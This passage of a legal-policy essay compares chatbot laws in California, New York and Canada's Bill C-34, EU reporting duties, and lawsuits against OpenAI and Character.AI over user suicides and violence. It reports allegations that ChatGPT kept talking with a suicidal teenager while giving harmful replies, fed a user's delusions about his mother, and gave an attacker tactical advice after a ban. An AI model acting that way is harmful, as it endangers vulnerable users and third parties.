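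Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, plus legal fees. The law also leaves every other legal duty in place, so an operator that showed a suicidal user the required notice can still face a claim that its chatbot encouraged the suicide.

New York's law took effect on 5 November 2025 (Mitrani, *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). *New York Senate Bill S3008C ("Part U, AI companion models")* (State of New York, 2025) requires operators to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, then refer the user to a crisis service. It defines self-harm to include injury without any wish to die, so it protects people who hurt themselves to cope. It doesn't require public reports, and only the attorney general can enforce it, so injured users can't sue under it. Penalties run up to $15,000 a day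 and go into a suicide prevention fund. A violation lasting a full year would cost at most about $5.5 million, which a large operator could afford.

The New York definition is also narrower. An "AI companion" has to remember earlier conversations, ask emotional questions unprompted and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical help. The operator of a general-purpose assistant could argue that the law doesn't cover the assistant, even if many people confide in it.

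Neither state's law mentions intent to harm others, although a separate New York bill did. The New York State Assembly's *A. 6767* (2025), from March of that year, would have required a protocol for physical and financial harm to others and let injured people sue. If a user threatened his brother-in-law, the bill would have required only a referral to a crisis service, not a warning to the brother-in-law.

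### Canada's bill

The Canadian government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026) on 10 June, four months after the Tumbler Ridge shooting. The bill would place duties on social media companies and on chatbot operators with enough users, and would create a regulator, the Digital Safety Commission. Its definition of a chatbot service covers any conversational system "capable of being used" to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. ChatGPT would probably qualify, regardless of the purpose OpenAI states for it.

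Under section 51, a chatbot must immediately interrupt the conversation if the user expresses suicidal thoughts, or says they intend to harm themselves or do something that could kill or seriously injure someone. It must then direct the user to a crisis service that is appropriate, available at that moment and staffed by people. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes this duty as almost certainly a direct response to Tumbler Ridge.

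Suicidal ideation is enough to trigger the duty, but a statement about violence must express an intention. "Some days I wish I wouldn't wake up" might therefore interrupt the chat, while a daydream about hitting a manager would not. This difference makes sense if the interruption is brief and the user can carry on talking. If it ends the conversation, the bill would cut off people who are only beginning to say how they feel, which OpenAI's Model Spec tells the assistant never to do to a suicidal user. The bill's wording allows either reading, and the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act* also says only that the service would have to "interrupt the conversation".

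Operators may have more trouble finding an appropriate service for violent users. Canada has a national 9-8-8 line for people thinking about suicide, but no equally well-known line for someone who wants to kill a relative. The duty could lead operators to send violent users to suicide counsellors, who would need training and a policy on when to call the police.

#### What the bill says about the police

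Section 17 of the bill tells the Commission to issue guidelines on when an operator "should" notify the RCMP, but the bill doesn't require operators to report anyone to the police for threatening violence. The guidelines would cover content that gives "reasonable grounds to suspect that there is a risk" of someone killing or seriously injuring "another individual", which excludes suicide. Like OpenAI, Canada would therefore treat the two kinds of intent much alike in the chat but differently in referrals to the police.

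The test in section 17 is much easier to meet than OpenAI's "imminent and credible risk". It doesn't include imminence, and Canadian courts take reasonable suspicion to mean a reasonable possibility, which is a lower standard than probability. The account OpenAI banned in June 2025 would probably have met it. So would many harmless accounts, since a great deal of angry writing suggests a possible risk. The Commission would have to narrow the test considerably for the police to cope with the reports.

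Chatbot operators could apparently ignore the guidelines without penalty, because following them isn't one of the operator duties that the bill makes enforceable. A court hearing a negligence claim might still treat the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does.

The disclosure rules are firmer. Each operator would have to give the Commission a digital safety plan that sets out its criteria, "if any", for notifying the police, how many times it notified them, which agencies it notified and the circumstances. The public version would omit the circumstances and anything that might harm an investigation. Canadians would still learn more than OpenAI revealed when it announced its 200 referrals. But the plan wouldn't have to include the number of accounts the operator banned without reporting them to the police, such as the Tumbler Ridge attacker's.

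Two smaller provisions are also relevant to that case. An employee could complain to the Commission about their own company, for example if executives overruled them, and ask that their name be kept confidential. Social media companies would have to keep violent content for a year after taking it down, but the bill does not require this of chatbot operators, whose records may be the only evidence of a threat.

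The three texts compare as follows.

| Question | California | New York | Canada's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it in force? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What must happen after a suicidal statement? | Referral to a crisis service | Detection and referral | Interruption and referral to a service with human staff |
| What must happen after a statement of violent intent? | Nothing | Nothing | The same interruption and referral |
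| Must the operator tell the police? | No | No | No, but guidelines would say when it should |
| What does the public learn? | The protocol and the number of crisis notices | Nothing | The operator's measures and the number of police notifications |
| Who can act on a breach? | Injured people | The attorney general | The Commission and prosecutors |

The Canadian penalties are by far the largest. DLA Piper puts the maximum administrative penalty at $10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and the maximum for the most serious offences at $20 million or 5%. An operator with $20 billion in revenue could face an administrative penalty of $600 million, though it could defend itself by showing that it had taken proper care.

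#### Why British Columbia wanted more

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia had asked for a requirement to report violent content to the police. Sharma, the province's attorney general, said the federal minister responsible, Marc Miller, preferred guidelines. The Government of British Columbia (2026) said it would keep asking for a "national reporting threshold" and was also worried about how long the bill would take to come into force. In September, after the magazine Mother Jones described the Tumbler Ridge attacker's chats, Sharma also asked Ottawa to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026).

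The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy argues against relying on mandatory reports because companies would have to monitor and disclose private conversations on a scale that fits badly with Canada's Charter of Rights and Freedoms. The centre also considers such reports a last resort and would put more weight on design and risk assessment, which can prevent a crisis earlier. But the need for a last resort is a good reason to do both. By the time OpenAI's reviewers saw the June 2025 account, better design could no longer have changed what the user had written.

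A shared threshold would still stop operators from competing over who reports least, and it would let users find out in advance what leads to a report. But a mandatory rule would also need separate responses for urgent and non-urgent cases. Otherwise, even if British Columbia gets its threshold, the police might not be able to tell which reports matter.

#### Where the bill stands

Prime Minister Mark Carney said in late September that Parliament would address AI safety that autumn, but it wasn't clear whether he meant this bill or another one (Karadeglija, 2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*). Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, reports that the Commons heritage committee planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November, and criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to later regulations.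 By 5 December the committee had one day of testimony left and expected to turn to amendments in the new year (MediaPolicy.ca, 2026, *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments*). Miller says he is open to changes, and the government has the majority to pass or block them.

Much of the argument has been about the bill's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, so the chatbot sections may pass with little debate. DLA Piper expects the provisions could take years to take effect even if Parliament acts quickly.

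### A duty to report in Europe

No legislature seems to have passed a law in 2026 that makes chatbot operators report users' threats, but the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 may already do so. Under Article 18, a company that stores information for its users must promptly tell the authorities if it becomes aware of information suggesting that someone has committed or is likely to commit a crime that threatens a person's life or safety.

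The article requires only a suspicion, not imminent danger. It doesn't cover suicide, which isn't a crime in EU countries. It's uncertain whether the article covers chatbots, because the Act was written with services such as social networks and cloud storage in mind. But a saved ChatGPT history is information that a company stores for a user, so one can reasonably argue that the article applies. If it does, OpenAI could be required to report the user who threatens his brother-in-law if he writes from Lyon, but could choose whether to report him if he writes from Los Angeles.

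### The suicide lawsuits

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. That August, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. They claim that ChatGPT was defectively designed, that OpenAI failed to warn users of its dangers, and that the company was negligent. The first two claims treat ChatGPT as a product. To win on defective design, the parents must show that the product was unsafe and that this contributed to their son's death. They don't need to show that OpenAI should have called anyone.

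In an amended complaint, the parents suing OpenAI challenge the rule that its assistant must never quit a conversation about suicide. They say that OpenAI used to have the model refuse such conversations and weakened this safeguard to keep users engaged. The rule is defensible on its own, but it becomes dangerous if the chatbot stays and gives harmful replies, as the parents allege it did.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In its answer, filed in November 2025, it said that Raine had had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. It also said he had misused the product and broken its terms, which require a parent's permission for users under 18.

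The more than 100 referrals only partly help OpenAI. They show that it offered help, but also that ChatGPT repeatedly detected the danger and the response never changed. Under California's new law, they would be recorded as crisis notices, with no sign that anything had gone wrong.

The 2026 order that grouped the Raines' suit with the one over Suzanne Adams's killing dealt only with how the California courts would manage the cases. It did not decide whether OpenAI was liable.

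The most useful early ruling on the product theory came in Megan Garcia's lawsuit against Character.AI and Google, which she brought after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway of a federal court in Florida let most of Garcia's claims proceed. Conway treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and she declined at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

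The distinction between a product's design and the ideas it conveys will matter in later cases. In 1991 a federal appeals court refused to hold a publisher liable to two people who had eaten poisonous mushrooms after relying on its encyclopedia, because product liability law covers the physical book, not the information in it. OpenAI can compare ChatGPT's answers to that encyclopedia, but the comparison is weaker for a chatbot that remembers a teenager's troubles, flatters him and adapts its replies to keep him talking.

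More families have since gone to court. Kristie Carrier is suing OpenAI after her daughter's suicide and has called the Canadian bill long overdue, according to CP24's *AI safety advocates say bill a good first step on regulation* (2026).

### The violence lawsuits

People harmed by a ChatGPT user face an extra difficulty in suing OpenAI, because they never used the product themselves. They can argue that ChatGPT's replies made the attack more likely and, separately, that OpenAI should have warned the victims or the police.

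| Case | Who was harmed | Main argument | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raine | The user | Unsafe design and missing warnings | He was already suicidal, and ChatGPT often referred him to help |
| Adams's estate | The user's mother | ChatGPT fed his delusions about her | It has not addressed the merits in public |
| Florida State University | A bystander | ChatGPT failed to connect signs of danger | It gave factual answers and had no duty to warn |
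| Tumbler Ridge families and British Columbia | People in the town, and the province | OpenAI should have told the police | The account did not meet its threshold in 2025 |

British Columbia sued OpenAI on 21 September 2026 in California, where the company has its headquarters. AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026) says the suit concerns the company's failure to report the attacker's violent activity on ChatGPT. The province asserts that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy", according to Owen (2026), in *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge mass*. It will have to prove that OpenAI had a duty to make that call, and that the police, who already knew the attacker, would probably have stopped her.

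Companies ordinarily owe a duty of care for what they make and do, but seldom for failing to stop somebody else. The argument about ChatGPT's own replies avoids that problem. If the chatbot gave the attacker tactical advice after the ban, as Mother Jones reported, the plaintiffs can say that OpenAI's product added to the danger. The attacker's second account may therefore matter more in court than OpenAI's decision not to report the first, although the public has heard far more about the first account.

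In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argues that it had no duty to warn anyone about the accused gunman. Florida case law gives that argument some support. In 1991 a state appeal court declined to impose a duty like the one in *Tarasoff* even on a psychiatrist. The legislature has since required some clinicians to tell the police about specific threats, but no similar statute covers chatbots.

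But Florida law also has precedents that help Elizabeth Mall, the injured bystander. The state's Supreme Court has let bystanders bring product liability claims since 1976, and it recognises a duty of care when someone's conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others. If Mall can show that ChatGPT's design increased the danger, OpenAI may be liable even without a duty to warn. Answering factual questions that a search engine would also answer is weak evidence that the design did so, while encouraging or refining a plan would be much stronger evidence.

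Both kinds of case raise a problem of causation. Courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one person responsible for another's suicide or crime, because the last act was someone else's free choice. They make exceptions when the act was foreseeable or when the defendant helped to bring it about. A long record of warning signs in a chat history makes either act easier to foresee, so plaintiffs can use the same records that help an operator protect people.

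By December 2026, no court appeared to have decided whether OpenAI owed a duty to the victims of a violent user. In April, Judge Seeborg ruled in the Soelberg case that the risk of users harming themselves and the risk of users harming others may not be the same, so a win for plaintiffs in one kind of case won't automatically help plaintiffs in the other.

### Does an operator have a special relationship with its user?

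A claim that OpenAI should have warned or protected somebody usually depends on a special relationship, like the one between therapist and patient in *Tarasoff*. In *Regents v. Superior Court* (2018), the Supreme Court of California explained what makes a relationship special. A student at the University of California, Los Angeles, had stabbed Katherine Rosen in a laboratory. Staff knew that he had delusions about his classmates. The court held that a university must use reasonable care to protect its students from foreseeable violence in class.

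It looked at several features of the relationship. One party depends on the other for protection, and the party being relied on has some control over the danger. The relationship covers a limited group, not the general public, and often benefits the party with the duty. When the relationship is with the dangerous person instead of the victim, the duty depends on whether the defendant can control that person.

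OpenAI's relationship with a suicidal user fits some of this. Someone who confides only in ChatGPT may depend on it heavily. OpenAI earns money from the product, decides how it replies and can see signs of danger that nobody else sees. But hundreds of millions of users are not a limited group, and OpenAI can't control what happens in a user's home. In *Nally*, the same court refused to find a special relationship between a suicidal man and the pastors who counselled him, though they knew him personally.

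In *Dyroff v. Ultimate Software* (2019), a federal appeals court rejected a similar claim against the operator of a social network. A man had died after buying contaminated heroin from someone he met on the site, and his mother sued. The court held that the operator owed him no duty of care because the site only gave users neutral tools for talking to each other. ChatGPT isn't neutral in that sense, because it writes every reply the user receives.

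The threatened brother-in-law has a harder case. He has no relationship with OpenAI, so he must rely on the company's relationship with the man threatening him, and it has little control over that man. OpenAI can close the man's account, which removes a source of help for the attack but also ends its only contact with him. Therapists can't control outpatients either, but California's Supreme Court still imposed a duty on them because they examine and treat their patients, which an operator doesn't do.

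If courts follow this reasoning, they will find it easier to recognise a duty to the suicidal user than to the stranger. Most people would expect the opposite after *Tarasoff*, and OpenAI's policy also takes the opposite approach, going furthest outside the company to protect the stranger. A court could still require quite different things for the two. Reasonable care for a suicidal user might mean better replies and an offer to alert a friend, whereas a warning may be the only thing that protects the brother-in-law.

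### Does monitoring create a duty?

The plaintiffs often rely on what OpenAI's software detected. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI confirms that its software detected the account and that people reviewed it. This evidence helps to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the danger. It also raises the awkward possibility that an operator would be safer in court if it had never monitored its users' conversations.

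Suppose two operators each have 1,000 users who write about attacking someone. The first operator finds and bans all 1,000 and reports the 200 who worry its staff most. One of the other 800 later kills somebody. The second operator has no monitoring, and one of its users also kills somebody. If liability depends on what each company knew, the first faces a lawsuit for not reporting the killer, even though it may have prevented several attacks, while the second can say it didn't know about the threats.

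American internet law once gave online services a reason not to moderate what their users posted. In 1991 a court held that CompuServe, an early online service, wasn't liable for defamatory material it hadn't reviewed. In 1995 another court treated its competitor Prodigy as a publisher, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online services from most claims over what their users post and over good-faith decisions to remove it.

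Section 230 probably won't protect operators from liability for what their chatbots say, because it covers material that somebody else provides and a chatbot writes its own replies. It may not block a claim for failure to warn either. In 2016 a federal appeal court let such a claim proceed from a woman whom two men had found through a modelling website and then raped. She alleged that the site's owner knew about the men, and the court held that a duty to warn her wouldn't have required the company to remove or edit anything users had posted.

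Monitoring doesn't automatically create a duty under ordinary negligence law. A person who takes on a task that protects others must do it with reasonable care, but is generally liable for doing it badly only if they increased the danger, took over a duty that someone else owed, or led somebody to rely on them. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge was relying on OpenAI's June 2025 review, and it left people there no worse off than if there had been no review, unless the ban made the attacker harder to watch. The monitoring is therefore better evidence that the danger was foreseeable than it is a basis for a duty.

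Choosing not to look for threats against others would protect an operator less than it might hope. New York requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal statements, and operators can't give the notice California requires without some detection. Software that scans every message for signs of suicide will process those threats too, so an operator that chose not to look for them would have to explain why. In a product liability case, a jury could decide that the failure to detect threats was a defect.

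The bill before the House of Commons of Canada doesn't explicitly settle whether operators must monitor what users write. Under section 12, operators needn't proactively search for "harmful content", but the bill defines that term by a fixed list that doesn't include an adult's statement that he wants to die. Section 51 requires the chatbot to respond to such a statement at once, which it can't do without checking what users write. In practice, the bill would require monitoring, at least by software, for stated intent to harm oneself and stated intent to harm others.

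American law requires companies to report child sexual abuse material they know about but does not require them to search for it. In 2023 Facebook sent about 17.8 million reports to the national clearing house, and Apple sent 267. The two companies offer different services, and Apple encrypts more of what it stores, but a gap that large also reflects how hard each one looks. A law that required chatbot operators to report known threats without requiring them to look could produce a similar gap, and the companies that looked hardest would face most of the legal risk.

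Lawmakers could remove operators' incentive to stay ignorant of threats by combining two rules. One would require every large operator to meet a minimum standard of detection, so that ignorance would be no defence. The other would protect an operator from liability if it followed a published procedure in good faith, whether or not it decided to report. California gave therapists similar protection in 1985 by specifying which steps would satisfy their duty. The protection should cover only the decision about reporting, so that an operator could still be held liable if its chatbot helped to plan an attack.

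### The prosecutors' letter

On 3 December 2026, Prosecutors Against Gun Violence sent AI companies a letter about chatbots and planned shootings. The letter has no legal force, and a request from prosecutors cannot create a civil duty.

The letter may still matter in later cases, because a company that received it will find it harder to tell a jury that it couldn't have foreseen such a use of its chatbot. Since the letter concerns gun violence, it also adds to the pressure to report more threats to others. Most gun deaths in the United States are suicides, and better detection of threats could also identify some users at risk of suicide. Under its present policy, OpenAI would not report those users to the police.
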